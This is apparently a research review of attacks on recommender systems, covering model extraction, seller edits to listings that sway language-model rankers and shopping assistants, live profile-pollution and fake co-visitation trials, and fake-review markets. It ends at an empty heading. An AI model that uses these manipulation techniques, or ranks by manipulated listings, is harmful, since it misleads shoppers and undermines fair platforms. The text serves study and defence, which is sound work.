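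Zhang and Chen's budget of 3,000 histories, each answered with 100 ranked items, requires far more than 3,000 requests. The attacker picks each new item in a history from the target's latest list, so each item takes roughly one request. Zhang and Chen do not say how long the invented histories are, so the next table uses the average length of real histories on Steam and the maximum lengths that Zhang and colleagues set for their models. It also converts the total requests into time, at the four requests a minute used for *Reverse Attack*.

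| Items per history | Based on | Requests for 3,000 histories | Time at 4 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 | average on Steam | 37,800 | about a week |
| 50 | maximum for Steam and Beauty | 150,000 | 26 days |
| 200 | maximum for MovieLens-1M | 600,000 | 104 days |

An attacker with several machines could finish sooner, so time is not the main obstacle. It may be harder to get the service to accept arbitrary histories. In the experiments, the attacker sends a list of items and receives recommendations. A shop or streaming service normally takes the history from its own records of an account or browser session, so the attacker would have to carry out each action on the site. Viewing a page takes little effort, but if the recommender learns from purchases, the attacker would have to buy things.

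Each history would also need a new account, or a fresh session on a site that personalises its pages for logged-out visitors. Three thousand accounts is half the number of users in MovieLens-1M and 0.9% of those in the Steam data. A typical poisoning attack uses that many accounts, but here the attacker would need them before the attack began. The platform would also record the fake actions. At 200 items per history, they would equal 60% of all the ratings in MovieLens-1M, so the attacker would be changing the model while trying to copy it.

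The experiments also favour the attacker by assuming long recommendation lists. NetEase Music shows five similar songs. A list of ten provides 19 comparisons for the surrogate's loss, against 199 from a list of 100, so the attacker might need about ten times as many histories to learn as much. But the number of queries probably depends more on the size of the catalogue than on the number of users, so copying the model of a platform with many users and a modest catalogue would take relatively few queries for the platform's size.

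By this measure, attacks that need less from the service look more practical than full extraction. *Reverse Attack* can gather its lists from public pages without any accounts, and making one request for each of 50,000 items would take nine days. Checking 100 two-item prefixes, as in *AlignPoison*, would take 200 actions. But both attacks then need fake profiles, and the target must be retrained before they can work.

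### Who could change a real user's history

Profile pollution avoids retraining but requires access to other people's accounts. Besides the malware that Yue and colleagues assume, the attacker could use a stolen password, a malicious browser extension or a web page that sends requests in the background. *Reverse Attack* cites an earlier pollution attack on YouTube itself. The attacker would have to compromise about 3,345 accounts to affect 1% of the users in the Steam data. Someone who could do that might well find more profitable uses for the accounts than promoting a game.

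### Training a model to mislead its copies

An operator can try to detect suspicious queries, but real users' histories are so irregular that invented ones are hard to spot. The operator can instead make the model's answers less useful for training a copy. Zhang and Chen propose a defence of this kind, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), and describe it as the first against extraction of recommenders.

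The operator trains a second model, the student, to copy the target as an attacker would. For each position in the target's recommendation list, GRO calculates which item would most increase the student's loss if placed there. It then adjusts the target so that this item scores higher than the current one.

In the worked example above, suppose the student has the scores listed there before training. The shop ranks the stove first. The student's loss would rise most if the rope were first instead, since the student gives it the lowest score of all. By the same calculation, the lamp should stay second and the rope should also be third. No real list can contain the rope twice, so GRO does not impose this order. It adds a penalty, the swap loss, which is the average over the *k* places of

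max(*t*(current item) − *t*(misleading item) + *m*, 0),

where *t* is the target's own score and *m* is a margin. The penalty pushes the rope's score above the stove's. The target still has to minimise its ordinary training error, which pushes back towards useful recommendations, and a weight λ sets the balance between the two. Once training is over, the operator discards the student and deploys the target as usual.

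Zhang and Chen tested GRO on BERT4Rec against Yue and colleagues' extraction, and compared it with shuffling or reversing each list. On MovieLens-1M and MovieLens-20M, GRO left the target more accurate and the attacker's surrogate less accurate than either alternative did. On Steam, GRO lowered the target's accuracy slightly more than the alternatives did, but it also lowered the surrogate's accuracy substantially. With shuffling or reversing, the surrogate there did as well as the target or even better. The pattern was similar when the attacker used NARM, a different type of model from the student.

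An operator would have to tune the defence for each service. The best λ was 0.1 on MovieLens-1M, 1.0 on MovieLens-20M and 0.001 on Steam, with no clear pattern. GRO also makes training slower, so Zhang and Chen first train the target normally and apply the defence afterwards.

The tests involve an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. GRO works mostly by rearranging items that were already going to be on the list, so an attacker who suspected it could ignore the order and learn only which items appear. The Steam results suggest that this might work, because the surrogate still matched the target when shuffling had destroyed the order. Zhang and Chen also measured success by the accuracy of the surrogate's recommendations, and did not test whether a pollution or poisoning attack designed on the misled surrogate would fail against the real model.

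## Experiments in which sellers change the text or images of their own items

Almost all the attacks described so far rely on user behaviour, either from fake accounts or as extra actions in a real user's history. A seller can more simply edit the title, description, tags or picture of their own product, which requires no fake accounts. Platforms expect sellers to make such edits, so the seller may not be breaking any rule.

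Researchers have mostly studied attackers other than sellers. Wang and colleagues' survey defines the attacker as someone who controls malicious users and only "occasionally" alters an item's features. None of the five attacks that Zhang and Chen reviewed relies on editing items. Their two objections don't apply well to such edits, because sellers already know their own products and an edit can take effect without retraining the recommender. The attack only works if the recommender uses the text or images that sellers provide.

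### From a description to a score

A recommender that uses items' text or images has an encoder, a neural network that turns a text or image into a vector and gives similar content similar vectors. It scores an item for a user by taking the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector, as in matrix factorisation, but the item's vector comes from its content instead of its purchase history.

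Suppose the camping shop's encoder produces two numbers, one for camping and one for climbing. The flask's description mentions a clip for a climbing harness, and the encoder gives it the vector (0.6, 0.8). Ana, who buys only camping products, has the vector (1, 0), so the flask scores 0.6 for her and ranks below a mug that scores 0.7. The seller then adds a sentence about making tea at a campsite, which changes the flask's vector to (0.8, 0.6). The flask now scores 0.8 for Ana and ranks above the mug. For Eva, whose vector is (0, 1), the flask's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

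The new text can affect recommendations without any retraining. The shop only has to run the encoder on the text and store the new vector, a step called re-indexing. The effect should be largest for new products, which have no purchases for the system to use instead.

Many recent systems add a second stage. After the encoder finds a few dozen candidates, a language model reads their descriptions and ranks them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An edit can influence either stage, and the language model reads the current text every time it ranks candidates.

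### Early attacks on pictures

The first experiments of this kind changed photographs. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) notes that shops commonly rely on sellers to supply images of their items. Its attacker cannot see inside the recommender, but raises an item's predicted relevance by making changes to its image that are too slight for people to notice. Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) also attacked recommenders through images, and Liu and Larson (2021) studied systems that use images to recommend items with no history. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines image changes with manipulated user interactions.

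Pixel changes may not survive the upload. *Beyond Covers and Titles* tested a pixel attack on short videos, assuming an attacker with full access to the model. The attack put the video in the top 500 for 91.5% of the intended audience before processing, but for only 0.6% after the compression, rescaling and cropping that a video platform might apply. A shop that compresses photographs less might leave more of the attack intact, but an outsider without access to the model would start with a weaker attack.

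### Changing tags

In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) attacked a two-stage recommender by changing one, three or five tags per film in a small MovieLens dataset with 365 users and 3,079 films. The attacker can see the system's recommendations but not its parameters, and tries to promote obscure films and demote popular ones.

To make an obscure film look popular, the attacker scores each candidate tag *t* for film *i* as

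log(P(*t* | popular) / P(*t* | obscure)) × similarity(*t*, *i*),

where P(*t* | popular) is the tag's share of all tags on popular films. Suppose a tag is four times as common on popular films and has a similarity of 0.5 to the film. Its score is 1.39 × 0.5, or 0.69. A tag that is 16 times as common but has a similarity of only 0.1 scores 0.28, so the attacker uses the first. To demote a popular film, the attacker reverses the ratio.

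The table shows the results after the language model's ranking, with one tag changed per film. Nazary and colleagues report accuracy as hit ratios, which correspond to whole numbers of hits out of 192, 178 and 66 cases. For the last two columns, a language model first wrote a description of every film, and the system took extra tags from these descriptions.

| Films | Cases | Hits before | Hits after | Before, with generated text | After, with generated text |
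|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 192 | 52 | 49 | 69 | 33 |
| In between | 178 | 42 | 46 | 48 | 58 |
| Obscure | 66 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The attack demoted popular films slightly and failed to promote obscure ones. When the attacker drew tags from a shared pool instead of tailoring them to each film, popular films gained, receiving between 69 and 78 hits.

Nazary and colleagues suggest generated descriptions as a partial defence, because films of medium popularity held steady or improved with them. But popular films lost 6% of their hits without the generated text and 52% with it, so on this measure the defence made the attack much stronger.

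The experiment also models a seller imperfectly, because the attacker changes tags on both popular and obscure films, and a seller could not normally edit a rival's listing. MovieLens lets users add tags, so an outsider might be able to change a film's tags there.

### Changing a tenth of a description

In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) used the same MovieLens collection but edited the film descriptions. They told a language model to change at most 10% of the words in one of three ways: adding emotional language, borrowing phrases from popular films for unpopular ones and vice versa, or both. The attacker needs the descriptions and a rough idea of which films are popular, and this information is often public.

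The next table gives the average position of the obscure films the attacker was promoting, so a lower number is better for the attacker. Sentence Transformer is an openly available text encoder. The final lists here use user profiles written by a language model.

| | Original | Emotional | Borrowed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, candidates | 31.53 | 28.65 | 28.54 | 25.16 |
| OpenAI model, final list | 7.00 | 8.25 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
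| Sentence Transformer, candidates | 21.01 | 33.00 | 29.23 | 32.16 |
| Sentence Transformer, final list | 5.27 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 7.50 |

With a second set of final lists included, promotion worked in eight of nine comparisons with the OpenAI model but in only one of nine with Sentence Transformer. Attempts to demote popular films moved them up in 16 of 18 comparisons. Nazary and colleagues conclude that small edits work for both promotion and demotion, but their figures support this only for promotion with the OpenAI model.

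Even that result is uncertain. Averages such as 8.25, 4.67 and, in one case, exactly 1.00 suggest that few of the attacked films reached the final lists, so one or two placements could change the result. The edits may also have been larger than intended, since the published example of emotional wording expands an 11-word description to 25 words. The paper describes the edits as hard to detect but reports no test with a detector.

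### Changing a few words of a title

An earlier study, *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found much larger effects with a different kind of edit, changing the titles of Amazon products. One of its targets was RecFormer, a language model that represents each user by the titles of past purchases. The attacker replaces words in a product's title with near-synonyms and keeps the changes that raise the model's score for that product.

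Changing about four words in each beauty product's title raised the share of users with the product in their top 50 recommendations from 0.46% to 2.84%. Adding fake user profiles was ineffective against the same model. In a separate comparison, exposure was 0.42% under Leg-UP, a fake-profile attack that did well against older recommenders, and 0.45% without an attack.

Writing a more attractive title was much less effective. When GPT-3.5 rewrote titles to appeal to customers, exposure rose only to 0.58%, and adding words of praise lowered it to 0.39%. The model evidently responded to wording in ways a copywriter would not predict. The attacker needed about 104 queries per product to find the wording that worked, and each query had to return the model's numerical score, which shops do not normally show.

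*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) uses language models to rewrite whole item descriptions. One version of the attack first trains the model on all the text in the dataset, which an attacker could perhaps collect from a shop's public pages.

### Covers and hashtags on new videos

The attack in *Beyond Covers and Titles* uses edits that any creator could make: a caption or sticker on the cover, a change of colour or crop, and three extra hashtags. The data come from MicroLens and include 100,000 users and 19,738 videos. The target model had no viewing data for the attacked videos, so it had to rank them by their content.

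For users with unrelated interests, the edits raised a video by an average of 32 percentile points, or about 6,300 places. The share of these users with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%, whereas a random video would be there for 2.5% of users. The increase is large, but few people would scroll through 500 videos, and the results do not show how often the video reached the first screen.

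Most of the gain had little to do with the intended audience. When the search used random words instead of ones chosen for that audience, the edited videos still rose by 25.7 points. They also rose by 25.6 points for users outside the audience. The model seems to have favoured certain visible edits for almost everyone, unlike in the camping shop, where the flask's seller gained campers but lost climbers. The gain fell to 19.3 points when the recommender also used learned vectors for established videos.

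### Language models as shopping assistants

A shopping assistant based on a language model can compare products from their listings. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how far rewriting a listing moves it in the assistant's ranking. They turned shopping questions from Reddit into requests to an assistant and paired each with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 test requests, they rewrote one listing and asked five language models to rank the ten again.

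The simplest attacker is a seller who asks a chatbot to rewrite a product's description so that a language model will rank it higher. This seller doesn't know the customer's request and can't query the assistant that ranks the products. When GPT-5 rewrote the description, the product rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.87 places, depending on which of five models did the ranking. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.20 places to a gain of 1.12. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites worsened the product's average position with all five ranking models.

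Standard marketing advice didn't help much. Bagga and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 fifteen sets of instructions, such as using an authoritative tone or adding frequently asked questions. Eleven did worse than the one-sentence request, and an automated search for better instructions outperformed all fifteen. These tests start with ten products that the retrieval stage has already chosen, so they don't measure whether rewriting would get a product into the ten.

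*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing text on 729 items, most of them products. Its score is the number of places gained divided by the largest possible gain, so in a list of ten, a score of 0.1 means a rise of 0.9 places. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Gain | Moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
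| Optimised strings of text | the model's parameters | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0% to 10% |
| One persuasive addition | nothing | 0.05 | 7% |
| Rewriting in several styles at once | nothing | 0.13 | 22% |
| Repeated search | rankings from the target | 0.18 | 24% |

Knowing the model's parameters helped attackers least. The attackers who knew them did not know the platform's instructions to the model, and text optimised for one set of instructions did not transfer well to another. Nimase and colleagues note that an attacker who knew the instructions might do better. They also re-scored one method's texts using their own test procedure and found a gain of only 0.05, compared with 0.25 under the method's original procedure.

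Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of a single added sentence as a price premium. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives this premium for three models that almost never choose the more expensive of two identical products. Premiums are harder to compare across models whose choices depend less on price.

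| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Few left in stock | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0% |
| Neutral fact | 2.0% | 0 or less | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 product. At equal prices, it chose the product almost every time whether the added text was the best-seller claim or a neutral fact, so a test without price differences would not have shown the difference between them. Relevance also mattered, since praise from audio experts was worth only 1.9% of the price of a coffee machine.

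These choices are much simpler than real shopping. One sentence can decide between two otherwise equal products, but a real assistant would usually compare products that differ in other ways too. Buecheler and colleagues present the test as a measure of susceptibility, not a prediction of what would happen in a shop.

### How much feedback helps

Three of these studies compare attackers with and without access to the target's responses.

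| Study | Measure | Best result without the target's responses | Best result with them | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, beauty titles | users with the item in their top 50 (0.46% before) | 0.58% | 2.84% | about 104 |
| *Beyond Covers and Titles* | rise in percentile points | 24.0 | 32.0 | 200 |
| Nimase and colleagues | share of the possible gain | 0.13 | 0.18 | about 74 |

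Feedback helped most with titles, where the attacker was looking for odd wording that happened to suit the model. In the other two studies, a seller could get most of the benefit without feedback. For the videos, the attacker chose the edits using a surrogate model.

Some of these experiments give the attacker more realistic feedback than others. In the video experiment, the attacker can see a video's exact rank for 500 users, which *Beyond Covers and Titles* acknowledges is rarely possible for a real creator. A seller could much more easily ask a public shopping assistant the same question many times and note where the product appears. But the attacker in *GEO-Bench* tests each edit on a fixed list, while a real seller would have to publish the edit and wait for the assistant to read it.

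### Advertising or manipulation

Sellers have always written descriptions to attract customers, and the studies disagree about when this becomes an attack. Buecheler and colleagues base the distinction on whether the description is true. They assume every sentence in their test is true of the product and say that real use would require checking the facts. Wording still affected the price premium, which ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across twelve truthful versions of one description.

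The detector in *SCI-Defense* (2026) is a language model that scores text on its persuasion tactics. It gives a low score to a single safety certificate stated plainly and a high score to many endorsements intended to pressure the reader. A listing full of true endorsements might therefore pass a check for accuracy but fail this one.

*GEO-Bench* classifies ten styles of rewriting as "white-hat", including adding statistics, quotations and citations. A language model given only a product description may well invent these, and the benchmark measures rank and detectability, not accuracy. Bagga and colleagues require rewritten listings to remain factual. The synonym attack on titles is harder to classify because it needn't include any false claim, but its only purpose is to influence the model.

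Fake reviews, such as those in RAGAN, are clearly deceptive, but they also require accounts, so they lose the seller's main advantage.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites evidence that AI shopping agents penalise products labelled as sponsored, so a seller may do better by putting the sales pitch in the product description than in a labelled advertisement. It also cites work that describes the manipulation of language-model search as a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller has a reason to edit its listing, but if all of them do, their gains may cancel out. Most of the gains reported above are for one seller whose competitors changed nothing.

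### Filtering and rewriting

A platform can try to catch manipulative text before ranking it. Nimase and colleagues tested two such filters, a list of promotional words and a language-model judge, and each wrongly flagged about 6% of original descriptions. The judge flagged 60% of the additions found by repeated search, but only 22% when a different language model had written them. The word list flagged 74% of the texts rewritten in several styles, but only 19% of those with added statistics.

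Together, the two filters reduced the gain from every kind of rewriting to 0.05 or less, but repeated search with the second model still gained 0.08, down from 0.18. They also flagged 10% of honest descriptions. None of the attackers had tried to deceive the judge, so a seller who did might do better. A third filter, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught only the optimised strings, because the other edited texts were more predictable than the originals.

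Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting titles before the recommender processes them gave partial protection. Bagga and colleagues added an instruction for the ranking model to list products with misleading or manipulative descriptions. They report that this penalized obvious manipulation, and conclude that the remaining gains came from better content. But the seller is trying to influence the same model that flags questionable descriptions, and a product with a better description is not necessarily a better product.

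### Ranking without the seller's text

*Beyond Covers and Titles* tests a more direct defence, ranking new videos mainly by their footage. The defence caps the length of the vector for the cover and title at a small value, γ. Because the user's vector has length 1, the cover and title can change the dot product by at most γ, whatever the creator puts in them.

The table compares this with training the model to resist edits. The undefended model takes the footage, cover and title as input. Recall is the share of relevant new videos that appear in a user's top 100.

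| Defence | Gain from edits, in percentile points | Change in NDCG@10 | Recall for new videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | | 0.113 |
| Training on altered image and text features | 16.5 | −13% | 0.142 |
| Training on altered image features | 2.4 | −36% | 0.149 |
| Training on realistic edits | 16.4 | −14% | 0.114 |
| Footage only | 0 | −3% | 0.164 |
| Footage with γ = 0.02 | 5.4 | −4% | 0.170 |

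When the attacker used unfamiliar keywords and fonts, the edits gained 18.9 points against the model trained on altered image features and 17.9 against the undefended model, so a defence that seems to offer strong protection gave none in this test. Training on realistic edits held up better but penalised honest creators, who lost 6.7 points when they simply repeated a video's title on its cover.

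Ranking by footage avoided most of these drawbacks, and on MicroLens it also found more relevant new videos. On a second, smaller dataset, it reduced the attack's gain by a similar amount but did not improve recall. Creators could still influence the ranking by changing the video itself. Replacing half of a video with footage from a popular one raised its ranking by 23.9 points, but the result is no longer the same video.

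A shop would find this defence harder to copy because it has no equivalent of the footage. The seller usually supplies the description, specifications and photographs, so the shop would need an independent source of information about a new product before it could ignore the seller's account.

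## Evidence from live platforms: researchers' trials and observed manipulation

Almost all the attacks described so far ran against the researchers' own models. Three teams who published between 2013 and 2019 tried attacks on working services instead. The services have changed a great deal since then, so the success rates can't be applied to the same companies today. More recent evidence comes from people who manipulate platforms for money, but it mostly concerns sales, search results and payouts.

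### Adding to one person's history

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) tested profile pollution on YouTube, Amazon and Google search. When someone visited a web page that the attacker controlled, the page made their browser send requests to the service in the background, and the service recorded these as the visitor's own views or searches. The attacker needed no password, malware or data about other users. For YouTube, the team relied on the company's published description of its recommender and used new accounts to check which videos led to which recommendations.

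In the main YouTube test, the researchers chose 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and tried to promote 25 videos from each. After polluting a new account, they opened 114 unrelated videos and checked the suggestions beside each one. The promoted videos appeared every time, for all 100 channels. Only two of the 20 to 40 suggestions depended on the user's history, and promoted videos took both places. This was the easiest case for the attack, since a new account has no other history to compete with.

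The attack also worked on a video that almost nobody had seen. The researchers uploaded two videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After fewer than 70 views of each, YouTube connected them and recommended the second to polluted accounts that had "watched" the first, but never to unpolluted accounts.

Real accounts were harder to influence. The researchers recruited 22 volunteers with long viewing histories and promoted a channel whose videos had about 2,000 views each. Fourteen volunteers saw at least one promoted video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. The paper doesn't report what their suggestions contained beforehand, but a channel this obscure is unlikely to have appeared that often by chance. Longer histories generally gave more protection, though one account with almost 3,500 viewed videos was recommended the promoted channel nearly 80% of the time.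 The volunteers checked right after the attack, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

On Amazon, Xing and colleagues tried to place 3,200 bestsellers on a user's home page and succeeded with about 78%. They did worse with randomly chosen products, because Amazon had few purchases linking obscure products to others. At the time, one of the home page's lists showed the top results for the user's latest search, so an attacker could place a product there just by submitting a search for its name. Four other lists depended on recently viewed products. The high success rate therefore reflects how directly the page responded to recent activity, and is weak evidence that a trained model would have been as easy to manipulate.

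The Google tests targeted search results, not recommendations. A short-term attack raised 371 of 846 pages already in the top ten results, but its effect lasted for four searches or ten minutes at most. A longer-lasting attack raised 851 of 4,959 pages, or 17%. The researchers tried 25 random sets of search terms for each page and kept the best, so a single attempt would have succeeded less than 17% of the time.

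Nearly all the effects of these tests stayed within accounts belonging to the researchers or to volunteers. The team described its attack as fragile. A service could require proof that each request came from its own pages, and YouTube could ignore a report that someone had finished a video sooner than it could have played. These measures would block this attack, but they wouldn't stop someone who had taken over a user's account.

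### Making two items look related

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the lists of related items that every visitor can see. They opened the target item and a second item, the anchor, in the same browser session. After enough of these fake co-visits, the service may list the target on the anchor's page.

A formula from YouTube's published description shows how many co-visits this could take. If visitors have opened items *i* and *j* together *w*ᵢⱼ times, and separately *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ times in total, the similarity of the two items is

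*s*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ / (*w*ᵢ × *w*ⱼ).

The version in Amazon's published work divides by the square root of that product instead.

Suppose visitors to the camping shop have viewed the lamp 200 times, including 50 times in the same session as the stove. The flask has never shared a session with the stove, and its maker wants it to rank above the lamp on the stove's page. The stove's own views affect both products' scores equally, so they cancel out. If the flask already has *v* views and its maker adds *n* co-visits, the flask passes the lamp under YouTube's formula when *n*/(*v* + *n*) exceeds 50/200. Under Amazon's, *n*/√(*v* + *n*) must exceed 50/√200.

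| Flask's earlier views | Co-visits needed, YouTube's formula | Co-visits needed, Amazon's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 667 | 165 |

An obscure product can reach the recommendation list with a few visits. YouTube limited this by excluding items with very few views. Real services also use information other than co-visits.

The attacker knew the public recommendation lists and, on YouTube, each video's view count. The team estimated everything else during a preparatory week, then attacked five services for three weeks from a single computer. It chose 40 target items at random on each service, half to promote and half to demote. The computer made about 2,400 to 3,000 co-visits every 12 hours. It checked the results twice a day and replaced anchors on which the attack kept failing.

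On YouTube, each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average. Those videos had over 600,000 views in total, or roughly 3,000 each, but these views predated the attack, so the number of people who later saw the promoted video could have been much smaller. The team chose anchor videos with 500 to 10,000 views because more popular ones would have required more computing power than it had.

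The results on the other services depended on what each one counted:

| Service | Outcome of promotion | What limited the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | fewer successes than on YouTube | views by registered users counted for more, so the team used ten accounts |
| Amazon | some obscure products reached new lists | products with more than about five recent sales had lists based on purchases |
| Yelp | each restaurant reached over 20 other restaurants' pages on average | lists had three places, and some entries never moved |
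| LinkedIn | about 15 more appearances per person on average | registration required detailed personal information, so the team used five real accounts |

On Amazon, Yang, Gong and Cai could not manipulate a list based on purchases without buying the products, so they did not try to fake purchases.

The trials had no comparison group of items that the researchers left alone. Recommendation lists change constantly, so some target items would have appeared on or dropped off a few lists anyway. Chance is unlikely to explain 200 new appearances per video, but it could explain more of the demotion results, where an item only had to disappear from a list.

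The study also included a smaller test of personal recommendations. The team registered 25 YouTube accounts, gave each a viewing history, and tried to get a randomly chosen video into their top ten recommendations using only fake co-visits made elsewhere on the site. The share of accounts that received the video rose with the number of fake co-visits. This is one of the few live demonstrations that an outsider can change an account's recommendations without using that account, although the test accounts were new and had at most 100 watched videos.

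The researchers saw recommendation lists change 24 to 48 hours after the fake visits, which is close to the daily retraining schedule discussed earlier.

Unlike Xing's tests, these trials changed what the public saw. The team kept them small, reported the weaknesses to the companies, and confirmed that the work was exempt from review by its university's ethics board. In its published statement, the team discusses the risk to the services and to users who received altered recommendations, but doesn't mention the restaurants and LinkedIn members whose pages it tried to demote.

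### A later trial with weaker results

*Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who controls a Wi-Fi router or proxy server and alters unencrypted web pages as they pass through. The altered pages make users' browsers visit chosen items on another site. To limit the harm, the researchers tried the full attack only on their own router and accounts. They tested fake co-visits separately with an automated program, usually for one week.

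They paired each target item with one anchor and checked that the target was not already on the anchor's list. The next table gives the share of pairs for which the attack succeeded. In the anonymous tests, the attack succeeded if the target appeared on the anchor's page for everyone. In the logged-in tests, which used different pairs, the target only had to appear for the account that had made the visits.

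| Service | Pairs per test | Shown to everyone | Shown to the visiting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market (Chinese app store) | 50 | 82% | 88% |
| Taobao (Chinese shopping site) | 50 | 30% | 44% |
| YouTube | 100 | 7% | 68% |
| Yelp | 50 | 0% | 4% |

The contrast on YouTube shows that one account is much easier to influence than the whole service. When a person watches two videos in succession, YouTube has good reason to link the videos in that person's recommendations but much less reason to link them in everyone else's.

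The Yelp result is harder to reconcile with the earlier study, in which each promoted restaurant appeared on more than 20 pages. Yelp may have improved its defences between the trials. The earlier attack also had advantages. Yang, Gong and Cai could try many anchors for each target and drop those that failed, while the later team had only one anchor per target. Yang, Gong and Cai also used registered accounts on Yelp, whereas the later test of public lists was anonymous.

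The number of visits probably mattered too. In the later YouTube test, each session took about four minutes of viewing and one minute of waiting. If the sessions ran one after another, the program could run only about 2,000 in a week, or 20 for each pair of videos. The earlier team made more than that every day. The later team's anchors were also far more popular, averaging 2.43 million views, compared with 75,700 for the seven on which the attack succeeded. The later test's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that YouTube had become secure.

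The attack on Taobao was less of a threat than the 30% figure suggests. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues analysed the site's lists and found that Taobao recommended only products from the same seller. A seller could therefore use the attack to place one of its products beside another of its own, but not beside a rival's bestseller. The anchor products had also sold only 2.4 units on average, and those on which the attack succeeded had averaged 0.8.

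The researchers also polluted the histories of their own accounts and checked the recommendations on the home page. On YouTube, the attack worked better when they first cleared an account's history, which fits Xing's results. On Taobao, none of the 50 target products appeared. The home page seemed to show products that Taobao wanted to promote, so a user's recent history had little influence on it.

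In another YouTube test, nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in each of 100 pairs. The target then appeared on the anchor's public list in 15 cases, compared with seven after anonymous viewing. The two tests used different pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few actions by registered users may affect recommendations more than many anonymous visits. The team did not post comments on Yelp because the comments could have misled customers.

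### The market for fake reviews

Unlike researchers, people who manipulate platforms for profit don't have to limit the damage they do. The best-documented market is for fake reviews on Amazon. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021; later published in *Marketing Science*) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020, it found 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. Totals across groups count some people more than once because sellers and reviewers could belong to several.

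A recruited reviewer buys the product with an ordinary account, posts a five-star review and receives a refund from the seller. About 15% of sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review as coming from a verified buyer. Sellers accepted only reviewers in the United States whose accounts already had reviews.

In the weeks after sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, their products received about twice as many reviews per week, and average ratings rose. The higher ratings lasted only two to four weeks. Sales rank and position in Amazon's search results were still better after more than four weeks, but sales fell once sellers stopped buying reviews.

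These changes alone don't prove that the reviews raised sales, because a seller might start advertising or cut prices at the same time. He and colleagues therefore used a short period in which Amazon deleted many reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period lost much of the benefit, but otherwise behaved like sellers who had bought them at other times. By comparing the two groups, they found that the fake reviews caused a significant improvement in sales rank. One-star reviews became more common after the campaigns ended, which suggests that many customers had received a worse product than they expected.

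The study did not measure whether Amazon recommended the products to more people, though Amazon plausibly did. Each recruited reviewer searched for the product, opened its page and bought it, and a recommender could use all of those actions as data. Extra sales to genuine customers would add more. But the higher sales could have come entirely from better ratings and search positions, without any change in personal recommendations.

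These campaigns also resemble CopyAttack's use of copied histories, since a recruited reviewer adds the target item to a genuine history. The seller gets a realistic profile without choosing any filler items, though the reviewer's other purchases may have nothing in common with those of the intended customers.

### Fraud for payouts, and enforcement

Streaming fraud can make money without influencing recommendations, although it is often mentioned as evidence that recommenders are under attack. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using automated accounts to stream songs, many of them generated by AI, and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he spread the streams over thousands of songs so that no single song would attract attention. Someone trying to get a song recommended would instead concentrate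 the streams on that song. The case shows that one person could run many accounts for years, but it isn't evidence that the accounts changed what other listeners heard.

Governments have acted mainly against fake reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case in February 2019 against a weight-loss supplement firm that had bought reviews on Amazon, and the UK's competition authority opened an investigation into fake reviews in May 2020. A US rule that took effect in October 2024 allows the commission to seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews. It also covers buying and selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes. Truthfully editing a product's description carries much less legal risk than paying for fake customers.

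Platforms enforce their rules more often, but this has not ended the trade. He et al. observed that Facebook deleted review groups and that new ones soon replaced them.

### What an attacker has to pay for

Views are the cheapest kind of activity to buy. In 2013, Xing and colleagues found sellers offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30. Yang, Gong and Cai disguised their computer's location with a service that cost about $10 a month. These prices are old, and a platform may not count the purchased activity. An attacker who buys 40,000 views can calculate the cost per effective view only after finding out how many of them affected the recommendations.

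Purchases are far more expensive. If each of the 1,200 interactions in KGAttack's MovieLens experiment were a purchase at $33, the average product price in the fake-review study, the attacker would spend $39,600. Recruiting 75 existing customers to buy only the target product, one for each of KGAttack's fake profiles, would cost $2,475 in refunds, plus fees and any commissions. A seller would recover part of that as sales revenue. An attack that needs carefully designed histories is therefore much less attractive on a platform that learns from purchases than the offline results suggest.

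Identity checks have a similar effect. LinkedIn's registration requirements and eBay's preference for registered users both reduced how much activity one person could easily produce, though neither stopped Yang, Gong and Cai's attack.

### Detecting coordinated activity

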